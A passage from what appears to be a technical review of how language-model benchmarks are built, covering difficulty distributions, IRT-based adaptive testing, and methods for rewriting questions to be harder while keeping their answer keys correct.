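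This bound is hard to use for checking a particular ranking. L is usually unknown, and anyone who knows how the lead varies with difficulty can calculate the score for the target mix directly. Sampling noise can also matter more than the mismatch. AIME25, the 30 questions of a 2025 US mathematics competition, has a mismatch of 0.079 with the uniform mix. If L is 30 points, the distortion is at most 2.4 points. The version of the theorem that allows for noise adds almost 9 points to this limit for 30 items with 32 attempts each, at 95% confidence.

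Sun and colleagues' second theorem applies when builders don't know where on the difficulty scale models differ. They prove that the uniform mix is then the only one that never understates the average lead. Suppose B leads A by 20 points on the harder half of the scale and ties on the easier half, so its average lead is 10 points. A benchmark with 80% of its items in the easier half would show a lead of only 4 points, and one with 80% in the harder half would show 16. But if B's lead were on the easier half instead, the second benchmark would show only 4. The uniform mix would show 10 points whichever half B leads on.

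The third theorem is about detecting progress during training. Suppose a model improves only on problems within a narrow band of difficulty. If the band is wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, it contains at least one item, and a statistical test will detect the improvement given enough attempts per item. A band no wider than that gap may contain no items, in which case the benchmark will miss the improvement however many attempts the model makes.

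The number of attempts needed can be very large. The test in the proof checks whether any item's success rate rises by more than √(2 ln(n/α)/k), where n is the number of items, k the number of attempts per item and α the accepted false-alarm rate. With 30 items, 32 attempts and α = 5%, the rise must exceed 63 percentage points. With 500 items and 8 attempts, it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This test is deliberately cautious and others would do better, but a benchmark with small gaps can still miss real progress.

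Sun and colleagues also tested their BenchFill method on AIME24, AIME25 and AIME26, the competition's question sets from three successive years. For each set, they fine-tuned a model to improve near a gap, then used BenchFill to write one additional item inside the gap. The model's improvement was statistically significant on all three 31-item sets but on none of the original 30-item sets.

The reported gains imply that the added item accounts for almost the whole effect. Correct answers to it rose by 23, 27 and 32 out of 32 attempts, so in the last case the model went from never solving the item to always solving it. This shows that one well-placed item can reveal a change, but it is weaker evidence that the model improved across a whole band of difficulty, because learning to solve one type of problem would produce the same gains.

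### Mismatch and gaps in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues calculated both measures for 25 popular benchmarks. Ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10 with the uniform mix, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table shows five examples.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
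| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

HumanEval is the only benchmark over both thresholds. Six of the eight with large gaps have 50 items or fewer, and gaps are almost unavoidable in a small benchmark. Thirty difficulties drawn at random from the uniform mix would have a largest gap of about 0.14 on average. The three AIME sets have largest gaps between 0.119 and 0.179, roughly as expected for their size. The same calculation gives 0.035 for a benchmark as large as HumanEval, so size does not explain HumanEval's gap of 0.165.

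The exact counts depend on the threshold. One benchmark has a mismatch of 0.099, while the statistical uncertainty in these values is typically about 0.011.

To test whether a more uniform mix gives better rankings, Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks until the rest were spread more evenly. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895.

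About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Three benchmarks did not improve. MATH-500 had the largest mismatch of the eight but gained only 0.028, so the size of the mismatch is a poor predictor of how much the ranking will improve.

### Is there a single difficulty scale?

Whether a mix is uniform depends on how the builder measures difficulty. Suppose nine items have IRT difficulties of −4, −3 and so on up to 4. On Sun and colleagues' scale they are evenly spread, with a mismatch of 0.03. If difficulty is instead measured by how often a model of ability 0 fails each item, the values are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. These cluster at both ends, and after rescaling to run from 0 to 1 the mismatch is 0.11, which is enough to put the benchmark in the group with large mismatches.

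This weakens the argument for the uniform mix as a neutral default. The IRT scale and the failure rate lead to different mixes, and a builder who doesn't know where models differ has no obvious reason to prefer the IRT scale.

Rescaling every benchmark to run from 0 to 1 causes further problems. A benchmark of only very easy items can have a mismatch close to zero if the items are evenly spread over their narrow range, so the measure can't show that a benchmark is too easy. Adding an item can also make a benchmark look worse. For example, adding a tenth item with difficulty 8 to the nine above increases the largest gap from 0.125 to 0.333, even though the benchmark can still detect everything it could before.

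A single ability scale also conflicts with the ranking flips that make the difficulty mix important. In the one-parameter IRT model that Sun and colleagues use, a model with higher ability has a better chance of answering every item correctly. Its lead can vary with difficulty but never becomes negative, so changing the mix can't flip a ranking, apart from noise. Models A and B can't both fit this IRT model, because A is better on easy items and B on hard ones. Flips require models to have different strengths, which a single ability score doesn't capture.

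Sun and colleagues tried IRT models with two and three kinds of ability on the 15 smaller benchmarks, but most of the fits were unstable. Most benchmarks had answers from only 12 models, which may be too little data to estimate more than one kind of ability, so the unstable fits don't show that one is enough.

Hakim found direct evidence against a single difficulty scale. On 7.7% of the 1,485 questions, models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion, by 28 percentage points on average. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because Hakim chose the questions after seeing the results. In a follow-up test on these questions with seven of the models, asking for brief answers reduced the large models' deficit from 44 to 15 points. The wording of a prompt can therefore change which questions are hard for a model.

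### Choosing different items for each model

The methods so far give every model the same items. Adaptive testing chooses items for each model while the test is running:

1. Fit an IRT model to the answers of many earlier models, so that every item has a known difficulty and discrimination.
2. Give the new model an item of medium difficulty.
3. Estimate its ability from its answers so far.
4. Give it the unused item with the highest information at that ability.
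5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test reaches a fixed length or the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted the two-parameter IRT model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then compared adaptive and random question selection on six other models, each tested at 61 to 94 points during training.

| Items | Measure (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
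|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | Variation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Variation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Variation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Rank distance, used to measure validity, is the gap between a model's ranks on two related benchmarks. Variation is how much the score fluctuates between successive points in training, relative to the overall improvement.

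With 100 items, most of the method's gain in validity comes from scoring by IRT ability instead of accuracy, while most of its reduction in variation comes from adaptive selection. With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly affects validity but still halves the variation. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, the method had higher validity and lower variation than random selection with fifty times as many items.

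Adaptive selection also avoids many questions with wrong answer keys, since these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

The number of items a model needs depends on its ability. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test at a fixed precision, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and over 80 midway. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, also stop at a fixed precision, and they choose at random among the five most informative items so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 items differed by an average of 0.157 units from estimates based on all 5,600. Such a small number of items is plausible, because 40 items that always match the model's ability and have a discrimination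 of 2 would give a standard error of 0.16.

Li, Tang and colleagues also found that ranking models by IRT ability instead of accuracy moved between 23% and 31% of them by more than ten places. Ten places is a small shift, because they evaluated more than 3,000 models.

A test meant only to rank models can stop once their order is clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) applies this rule. With 2% of the evaluation budget, it reaches a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.75 with the full ranking, 0.13 higher than random selection.

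Adaptive testing is harder to apply to newly generated benchmarks. Fluid Benchmarking could use the published answers of 102 models, but a new item has no answers, so the builder first has to run a panel of models on it. Adaptive testing also works less well for models that are stronger than all the earlier ones. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, such a model quickly reaches the items that no earlier model solved, which the IRT model can't rank by difficulty.

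### Which mix to aim for

The best items for comparing models of similar ability have a difficulty close to that ability. The table shows the average information per item for three mixes, assuming a discrimination of 1.

| Difficulty of the items | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Uniform from −4 to 4 | 0.12 | 0.062 |
| All at 4 | 0.018 | 0.25 |

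A benchmark concentrated at difficulty 0 needs about half as many items as a uniform one for a model of ability 0, but provides less than a third as much information for a model of ability 4. The uniform mix is therefore reasonable when abilities are unknown or vary widely, as they do over a training run. For a leaderboard of the strongest current models, most of its easy items would be wasted.

Neither mix measures how often a model will succeed on the problems people give it. To estimate that, the score has to reflect the difficulty of those problems, even if most of them are too easy to separate models. If 80% of a company's problems are easy, it should choose model A, although B is better at hard problems. Sun and colleagues' framework accepts a target mix based on real use, but they tested it only with the uniform mix. A builder who wants a realistic mix would first have to estimate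 the difficulty of a sample of real problems.

The mix of easy and hard items can differ from the mix in the real problems, since weights can correct the difference. The standard error of model A's success rate on the company's problems is 2.8 points with 80 easy and 20 hard items, and 2.7 points with 66 easy and 34 hard items weighted back to 80% and 20%. The extra hard items don't reduce precision here, and they make it easier to compare strong models. If the builder also publishes a separate score for each difficulty level, users can apply the weights that fit their own problems.

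## Rewriting easy drafts into harder questions

When a pool has too few items at some level of difficulty, the builder can have a generator rewrite easier ones. A rewrite can make a question harder in very different ways, some of which require no extra reasoning.

### Six ways to make a question harder

The table shows six ways to rewrite this arithmetic question: "Mia buys 4 notebooks at €3 each and pays with a €20 note. How much change does she get?" The original answer is 20 − 4 × 3 = €8.

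| Move | Rewritten question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain another inference | Mia buys 4 notebooks at €3 each, pays with a €20 note and spends all her change on pencils at €2 each. How many pencils does she get? | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
| Replace a given number with a sub-problem | Mia buys 4 notebooks and pays with a €20 note. Each notebook costs half as much as a €6 pen. How much change does she get? | 20 − 4 × (6 ÷ 2) = €8 |
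| Add a binding constraint | Mia needs 4 notebooks. They cost €3 each, but the shop sells them only in packs of 3. She buys as few packs as she can and pays with a €20 note. How much change does she get? | 20 − 6 × 3 = €2 |
| Add irrelevant detail | Mia has 7 pencils at home. She buys 4 notebooks at €3 each for her 9-year-old brother and pays with a €20 note. How much change does she get? | €8 |
| Disguise the wording | With a €20 note, Mia settles a bill for four notebooks priced at €3 apiece. What sum does the cashier hand back? | €8 |
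| Demand a more abstract concept | Mia buys some notebooks, all at the same price in whole euros, and gets €8 change from a €20 note. How many combinations of quantity and price are possible? | 6 |

The first two moves each add one step. A chained step comes after the original calculation, so the item needs a new key. A sub-problem comes before the calculation. Here its answer is the original price of €3, so the old key is still correct.

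A constraint is binding if it changes the solution. If Mia needs four notebooks and they come in packs of three, she has to buy six. With packs of two she could buy exactly four, and a model that overlooked the packs would still get the right answer.

Irrelevant detail and new wording don't change the calculation. They make a question harder only for models that misread it or try to use every number in it. That difficulty is fair in a benchmark of careful reading but irrelevant to a benchmark of arithmetic.

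Only the last rewrite needs a new idea. The notebooks cost €12 in total, so the solver has to count the ways to write 12 as a quantity times a price. There are six, because 12 has six divisors.

A related approach uses Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. Its revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. The question about Mia's change is at the "apply" level. A generator could move it up to "analyse" by asking, "A pupil answers €17. What mistake did the pupil make?" (The pupil subtracted the price of only one notebook.) However, the levels describe kinds of thinking, not difficulty. Most models may fail to recall an obscure date, which is a task at the lowest level, while nearly all of them could explain the pupil's mistake.

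Generators often combine several changes in one rewrite. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewritten competition problems by a similar list of six strategies, which also includes swapping in new numbers. It classes new wording, distracting information and new numbers as "surface" strategies, and extra steps, changed constraints and a changed target as "deep" ones. More than 60% of the rewrites used at least two strategies, and 44.3% mixed surface and deep ones. When a model fails a rewrite that combines strategies, it is hard to know which change caused the failure.

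### Where the moves come from

These rewriting techniques predate generated benchmarks. *Guiding the Growth* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) defined a question's difficulty as the number of inference steps needed to answer it. Its system started with a one-step question and added a step with each rewrite, either by replacing a name with a description that the reader had to resolve or by adding another condition.

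Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) popularised the approach with Evol-Instruct, which they introduced in *WizardLM*. They prompted ChatGPT to rewrite instructions by adding constraints, asking for more reasoning steps or complicating the input. Four rounds of rewriting turned 52,000 instructions into about 250,000. They used these to train a model, and bad examples do less harm in training data than in a benchmark.

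*Benchmark Self-Evolving* (2024) applied similar rewrites to evaluation. Its language-model agents made existing test questions more complex, added noise to their context, or paraphrased them, and a separate agent checked the results.

### Feeding the hardest items back

Asking a generator once for a hard question achieves little, as GPT-4o mini's requested difficulty levels showed. Newer methods therefore put the request in a loop and use some measure of difficulty as feedback. BenchMaker, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, writes new items instead of editing old ones, but it uses the hardest existing items as examples:

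1. Label each item with γ, the share of the generator's own answers that disagree with the key.
2. Multiply γ by 0.9^(t/8), where t is the number of times the item has already served as an example.
3. Take the 16 items with the highest results, pick 8 at random and show them to the generator.
4. Ask for a harder item that tests different knowledge. Of five candidates, keep the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples.
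5. Add it to the pool and repeat.

The second step keeps the same few items from dominating. An item that has been used as an example 16 times retains 81% of its original score.

The generator also gets a list of strategies that it wrote itself for the subject, and the loop gradually introduces the harder ones. For example, questions can go from one reasoning step to more than six, from applying a concept directly to applying it in a novel way, and from common topics to rare ones. A rare topic makes a question harder by testing obscure knowledge, which may have little to do with reasoning.

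In mathematics, the panel's error rate on the hardest fifth of the items was 51.5% without the loop. Feeding back hard examples raised it to 68.3%, and adding the strategies raised it to 76.8%, slightly above the 75.2% on the human-written benchmark. Meanwhile, a judge model's score for whether questions were well defined and answer keys correct fell from 1.02 to 0.99 and then to 0.93, where the human benchmark scores 1. Some of the added difficulty therefore probably comes from defective items. The judge's score is an average over all items, and γ tends to push defective items into the hardest fifth, so defects may be more common there than the average suggests.

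One sample item from Yuan and colleagues shows how a loop can add length without much substance. It describes an apartment building with irregular balconies, a wing 10 metres long, safety regulations and an "accompanying diagram" that doesn't exist. Each balcony's area is the integral of 3x² + 2x + 1 from 0 to 2, and the question asks how likely it is that a randomly selected balcony is larger than 8 square metres. The integral is 14, and every balcony has the same area, so the probability is 1. The answer key is correct, but the only calculation in the problem is one routine integral.

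### Training a model to rewrite

BenchMaker changes only the generator's prompt, while RIDE trains a model, Qwen3-8B, to write harder versions of mathematics problems. Li, Xu and colleagues first had 35 models answer 2,000 problems. They then added 400 artificial respondents that imitate the patterns in the real answers and fitted the one-parameter IRT model to estimate each problem's difficulty.

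Running 35 models on every rewrite during training would be very slow. To avoid this, they trained a small neural network, the ranker, to predict from the text of two problems which one has the higher IRT difficulty. The rewriting model earns a reward for each rewrite:

R = ½ [p(new is harder) − p(old is harder)] + ½ C

The two probabilities come from the ranker. C is 1 if another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the rewrite to be correct, and −1 if not. If the ranker gives a correct rewrite an 80% probability of being harder, the rewrite scores ½(0.8 − 0.2) + ½ = 0.8. An incorrect one scores −0.05 even if that probability is 95%. A rewrite judged incorrect can never score higher than one judged correct.

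The reward is only loosely connected to measured difficulty, because no model attempts the rewrites during training. The ranker's AUC is about 72%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The ranker was also trained on existing problems, so the rewriting model may learn to produce kinds of text that the ranker wrongly scores as hard.

The gains from training were modest. Training raised the ranker's average probability that a rewrite is harder than its original from 74.6% for the untrained Qwen3-8B to 80.2%, and the share of rewrites that GPT-5 judged correct from 40% to 42.5%. More than half of the trained model's rewrites were still wrong or unsolvable, so the builders had to filter them with GPT-5 and check the remaining ones by hand.

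They applied the method to the 30 problems of AIME24 and the 40 of AMC23, another competition. Models lost 21.7% of their original score on average, but the losses varied widely. Llama 4 Scout went from 9 correct answers on AIME24 to 1, and GPT-5 from 28 to 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing on either set. The rewrites thus lowered the scores of weak models much more than they created headroom for strong ones.

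Even these losses don't all reflect harder mathematics. When Li, Xu and colleagues examined rewrites that used only surface strategies, accuracy still fell by 11 points on easy problems, 13 on medium ones and 19 on hard ones. They conclude that models are sensitive to superficial changes. Memorisation is another possible explanation, since both competitions were public before most of these models came out and the training data may have included the original answers.

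Their main example of a successful rewrite also raises doubts. The original problem is about someone who repeatedly picks 10 marbles from a bag of 100, and asks how many picks give a 95% chance of having seen every marble. The rewrite raises the target to 99% and tells the solver to use two standard tools, the Poisson approximation and the union bound. That leaves only one inequality to solve:

100 × e^(−n/10) ≤ 0.01

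The smallest solution is n = 93, which matches the key. But the exact answer for the process the rewrite describes is 88. The constraint is binding because it changes the answer, but it also reveals the method, so the rewrite may well be easier than the original.

### Evolving problems under a fitness score

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvolMathEval*, borrow their search method from software testing. They treat problems as a population and let only the hard ones survive:

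1. Choose whole numbers from 1 to 20 for five unknowns and write five linear equations that these numbers satisfy. The answer is known before the problem exists.
2. Mutate the problem by adding unrelated equations, vague conditions or a background story.
3. Cross two problems, so that the solver needs the answer to the first one to set up the second.
4. Calculate a fitness score, which is meant to measure difficulty. Problems that score too low go through another round.

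The procedure stops after two rounds because further ones make the problems wordy and hard to read.

The fitness score adds up features of the text, such as the share of irrelevant information, the variety of words and the number of equations. Each feature's weight depends on how strongly that feature correlated with models' accuracy in an earlier test. These correlations were weak. The strongest, for irrelevant information, was −0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Unexpectedly, models did slightly better on problems with more equations, so the score counts extra equations as making a problem easier. Models also did slightly better on problems that a language model had rated as harder, although that correlation could be due to chance.

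The score is still somewhat useful for sorting problems by difficulty. Nine of ten models did worse on problems scored as hard than on those scored as easy. The difference was 15 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but less than one point for DeepSeek-R1.

Wang, Liu and colleagues left out one kind of change at a time to find out which kinds made problems harder. The table shows the share of final answers that four of the models got right.

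| Model | All changes | No crossing | No formula changes | No wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.8% | 74.1% | 44.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| o3 | 68.2% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 48.7% | 57.1% | 19.3% |

For three of the four models, crossing two problems lowered accuracy the most. Some loss is inevitable, because a model that solves a single problem 74% of the time would solve two in a row about 55% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 solved both only 27% of the time. It solved the first of the two only 36% of the time, compared with 74% for similar problems on their own. Models often skipped the first problem and went straight to the second, so crossed problems also test whether a model notices that it has two tasks.

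The best-known result comes from three older sets of school mathematics problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS. After evolution, the accuracy of 12 models was on average 48% lower relative to their original scores. Their average accuracy on the evolved sets was 42% for GSM8K, 56% for SVAMP and 48% for MAWPS.

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to a tendency they call the "Pseudo Aha Moment", in which a model drops a long calculation in favour of a convenient but invalid shortcut. One of their mutations plants such a shortcut by adding a vague condition that links the unknown to an easily found quantity. In Mia's case, the condition could be that she got back roughly half of her note. A model that relies on it answers €10, although the exact prices give €8.

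On problems with a planted shortcut, the shortcut accounted for between 77% and 100% of each model's errors. This is good evidence that planted shortcuts mislead models. It doesn't show that shortcuts cause most errors in mathematics generally, because the count left out problems without them. Resisting a misleading hint is also a different skill from solving a longer system of equations.

### Aiming at a target difficulty

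The previous three methods try to make problems harder, but none of them controls by how much. BenchFill, the procedure that Sun and colleagues used on the rook puzzle, aims at a particular difficulty, namely the middle of a gap between two neighbouring items:

1. From a memory of items with known difficulty, retrieve the four closest to the target. These are the parents.
2. Show the generator one parent at a time, along with the target and up to 16 other items from just below and just above it. Ask for four variants of each parent.
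3. Have another model check the keys and discard variants that fail.
4. Run the panel on the remaining variants and estimate their difficulty by online calibration.
5. Add them to the memory and repeat, until one is within 0.01 of the target or eight rounds have passed.

The panel attempts every valid variant, so the feedback is a measured difficulty rather than a guess from the text. The memory also improves during the search, because a variant near the target can become a parent in the next round.

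Even in the first round, before the generator got any feedback, higher targets led to harder variants on most of the benchmarks. This contrasts with the near-zero correlation for GPT-4o mini's requested levels. The newer generator, MiniMax-M2.7, may be better at judging difficulty, but it also had examples with measured difficulties to compare against.

Sun and colleagues tested BenchFill by inserting three items into each of eight benchmarks and measuring how much this reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps. The baseline generated the same number of variants, but from randomly chosen parents and without neighbouring examples or a memory. The ideal is the reduction that would come from placing three items exactly in the middle of the largest gaps.

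| Benchmark | Baseline | BenchFill | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 6.9% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| AMC23 | 24.5% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| Gaokao2023en | 11.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| MMLU-Pro Biology | 22.2% | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 14.9% | 21.1% | 23.4% |
| Average of all eight | 17.5% | 32.7% | 35.1% |

An item in the middle of a gap cuts it in half, but the ideal reduction is below 50% because gaps that ranked fourth or lower can enter the top three once the three largest have shrunk.

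BenchFill achieved 93% of the ideal reduction on average, compared with half for the baseline, so the search helps. Quality was less of a problem than with RIDE, since all 24 selected items passed review by human experts.

These results show that BenchFill can fill gaps, but not that a filled benchmark is better at detecting progress in an ordinary training run. The closest evidence is the test on the three AIME sets, where BenchFill's added item revealed improvements that the baseline's item did not. However, Sun and colleagues had produced those improvements by fine-tuning models near the gap. They have also released larger filled versions of AMC23 and the three AIME sets, with 50 to 80 items each. A stronger test would be to track several ordinary training runs with both the original and filled sets, and check which set first shows gains that other benchmarks later confirm.

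BenchFill also has no control over where the difficulty comes from. Any variant with the right failure pattern will do, and some differ from their parents only in their numbers. One AMC23 problem asks for how many integers n the following expression is a real number:

√((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3))

BenchFill's variant replaces the 3 with a 1. This changes the answer from 901 to 91, but solving the problem requires the same kind of case analysis.

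A variant of an AIME25 problem makes a more meaningful change, this time to make the problem easier. The original asks for the expected number of regions in a disk divided into quadrants by two perpendicular diameters and then cut by 25 random chords, each connecting two different quadrants. Chords between neighbouring quadrants cross one diameter and chords between opposite quadrants cross both, so the solver has to treat them separately. The variant has one diameter and eight chords, each connecting the two halves of the circle. Every chord crosses the diameter, and any two chords cross each other with probability ½. The expected number of regions is 1, plus 9 for the lines, 8 for the crossings with the diameter and 14 for the expected crossings between chords, which gives 32. Replacing the quadrants with halves removed this casework, and the estimated difficulty fell from 0.750 to 0.674.

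### Two limits on harder rewrites

All of these methods need a generator that can make a question harder without making it invalid. *CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles. Generators struggle to write problems much harder than those they can reliably reason about, and forcing a problem to be more complex often makes it contradictory or unsolvable.

Their own system, which produces training data, gives the generator six strategies for making a question harder. For example, it can reverse a problem, so that the solver has to construct an input that leads to a given result, or hide a known theorem in a story. The generator has up to eight rounds, but it stops as soon as a new version seems easier than the last one or a checking model, Qwen3-32B, labels it unsolvable.

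The first limit shows up when different models generate the questions. Peng and colleagues ranked the hardest solvable questions from each model on a scale from 0 to 100. With the same instructions, the average rank was 26 for Qwen3-0.6B, 46 for Qwen3-8B, 55 for Qwen3-32B and 78 for GLM-4.6, a much larger model. These ranks are less reliable than failure rates because they combine a language model's comparisons with a small network's prediction of whether Qwen3-8B would solve the question.

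Training can raise the ceiling. After reinforcement learning on cases where its earlier rewrites had failed, Qwen3-8B reached 58.5, slightly above the untrained model four times its size. A generator can also get around the ceiling by choosing the answer first and building the problem from it. For example, it can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which are hard to find from the product. EvolMathEval's equations use a simpler form of the same principle. This only works for problems that are easy to build from their answers, which excludes most questions in fields such as law and medicine.

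The second limit affects small models most. Over successive rounds, the share of solvable questions stayed high for GLM-4.6 but collapsed for smaller models. Detailed instructions on how to add difficulty could make this worse. Qwen3-0.6B lasted an average of 2.4 rounds before the loop stopped when it was simply asked for a harder problem, but only one round when it was given the six strategies.

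One of the example rewrites in Peng and colleagues' instructions to the generator sets an impossible task. It starts from a simple problem, finding the number that makes up more than half of a list. The harder version asks for all values that make up more than 1/K of a long data stream, using one pass and memory proportional to K. Misra–Gries, the algorithm named in the example, finds a short list of candidates under these conditions but needs a second pass to confirm which of them qualify. Each added constraint is reasonable by itself, but no algorithm can always give the exact answer in one pass with so little memory.

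A checking model can catch many such failures, but its ability is limited too. Three experts with PhDs reviewed 200 questions that CoDiQ had accepted or rejected, and found that 82% of the accepted ones were valid. At that rate, a benchmark of 500 items would contain 90 defective ones, which is far more serious in a test than in training data. Of the rejected questions, 10% were valid, but the checker had judged them unsolvable because they were too hard for it. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox". These may be the most valuable questions for a benchmark of frontier models, and a checker weaker than the models under test is likely to reject them.

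## Keeping the answer correct after a rewrite

Rewriting a question often changes its correct answer. For example, if Mia has to buy in packs of three, her change falls from €8 to €2. The generator may get the new answer wrong, because a question that is hard for the models being tested may also be hard for the generator.

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewriting a question leads to a wrong answer key. It applied three earlier rewriting methods (Auto-Dataset, ITD and VarBench) to GSM8K and MATH. These methods are meant to produce fresh versions of old questions so that models can't rely on memorised answers, not to make the questions harder. The answer key was correct for 87% to 95% of the rewritten GSM8K items, but for only 80% to 87% of the MATH items.

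Under Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct answer keys fell from about 90% at levels 1 and 2 of MATH to between 75% and 80% at levels 4 and 5, the hardest. But the shares of clear questions and of solvable questions stayed between 89% and 100% at every level. Wrong keys are therefore the main risk for hard items, and rewrites that deliberately add difficulty probably have more of them.

A sound item needs a question that describes a single calculation and an answer key that matches the result of that calculation. Most safeguards protect only one of these two requirements.

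### Building the solution before the question

Instead of writing a harder question and then trying to solve it, a builder can change the solution, compute the new key and write the question last. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2024), in *DARG*, did this with graphs of the solution steps. Their procedure would work like this for Mia's notebooks:

1. A language model turns the problem into a graph of numbers and operations: 4 × 3 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8.
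2. A program computes the answer from the graph. If it differs from the known key, the model has to draw the graph again.
3. The program changes the graph by a fixed rule. For example, it replaces the price of 3 with 6 ÷ 2.
4. The program computes the new key from the new graph.
5. A language model writes a question that matches the graph.
6. A model solves this question by writing and running code. If the result differs from the key, the question needs another revision.

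The arithmetic in the fourth step is reliable, but the question written in the fifth may describe a different calculation. When Zhang and colleagues inspected a sample of rewritten GSM8K questions, 92.5% matched their graphs. Only 37.5% matched when the model reviewed its own text instead of running code. The sample came from questions that GPT-4 Turbo had failed, which probably contain more defects than the rest, so the overall match rate may be higher than 92.5%.

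Another way to work from a known solution is to hide some of the information the solver needs. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) start with a simple problem and its answer, then build a context in which the solver has to find or infer some of that information. Mia's question could put the price of a notebook in the middle of a ten-page catalogue. The answer is still €8, and the generator never has to solve the finished question. However, the added pages could accidentally change the answer, for instance by mentioning a discount.

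Patel and colleagues argue that if a model writes a hard problem and then solves it to get the answer key, the problem can't be beyond that model. This argument is a good reason to start from the solution, but it is slightly too strong, because a model that solves a problem once may still fail it nine times out of ten.

*BenchEvolver* takes the same approach to programming problems. A language model changes the reference program so that the old algorithm no longer suffices, and then writes a question for the new program. Running the new program produces the expected outputs. In one original problem, the task is to find who holds the largest number that nobody else has, which takes a single pass through the data. A rewrite requires the answer for up to 500,000 stretches of a list, and a separate pass for each stretch would be far too slow. A further rewrite requires it for paths through a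 tree.

GPT-5.4 mini produced at least one accepted rewrite for 45 of 65 original problems when it started from the solution, and for 29 when it started from the question. Another language model judged 97.7% of the accepted solution-first rewrites valid, against 79.3% of the question-first ones. Removing the generator's record of earlier attempts also lowered validity, to 86.2%.

The accepted rewrites were much harder than the originals. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 96.5% to 69.6% on problems of medium difficulty and from 87.0% to 45.7% on hard ones. Some of this drop is a selection effect, because the pipeline accepts only rewrites that its target models often fail. But GPT-5.5 played no part in the selection, and its success rate on the hard problems also fell, from 97.1% to 62.3%. The drop is unlikely to come from confusing questions, because expert programmers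 who didn't know which problems were rewrites gave the rewrites an average of 4.83 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 4.45 for the originals.

### Programs that produce whole families of items

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, have a language model turn each problem into a program that can produce many items. The program has three parts. For Mia's problem, they could be:

- A template: "Mia buys n notebooks at €p each and pays with a €c note. How much change does she get?"
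- A generator that picks whole numbers for n, p and c so that the note covers the bill.
- An answer program that returns c − np.

With the original numbers, the answer program must return the known answer, €8. This is a strong check because most mistakes in the program would change that answer. Experts reviewed 209 new variants of competition problems made this way and accepted all of them. The true error rate is therefore probably below 1.4%, or below 2.0% if variants of the same problem tend to fail together.

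To make a problem harder, the language model changes the calculation itself. If notebooks come in packs of k, Mia has to buy k⌈n/k⌉ of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and her change is c − pk⌈n/k⌉. This version has no known answer key. When the harder problem includes the original as a special case, the original answer can serve as a partial check. With packs of one, for example, Mia's change should again be €8. One of VeRA's hardened geometry problems replaces a right angle with an arbitrary one, so setting the angle to 90° should give the original answer of 468. This check wouldn't test the new cases, though, and Cheng and colleagues rely on a model judge instead.

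The hardened items were much less reliable than the simple variants. Of 2,299 that had passed every automatic check, experts accepted 75.4% at first and 95.1% after repairs. The faults included answer programs that mishandled boundary cases, questions with two possible readings, and random numbers that made a problem trivial.

People can also write the template and the answer program themselves and leave only the settings to a model. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma et al., 2025) does this for three tasks. In one, objects move and turn on a square board, and the solver must work out where they end up. The settings include the board's size and the number of moves. A designer model proposes settings, a simulator creates questions with answers, and the target model attempts them. The designer then receives the target's accuracy and proposes new settings, for ten rounds in total.

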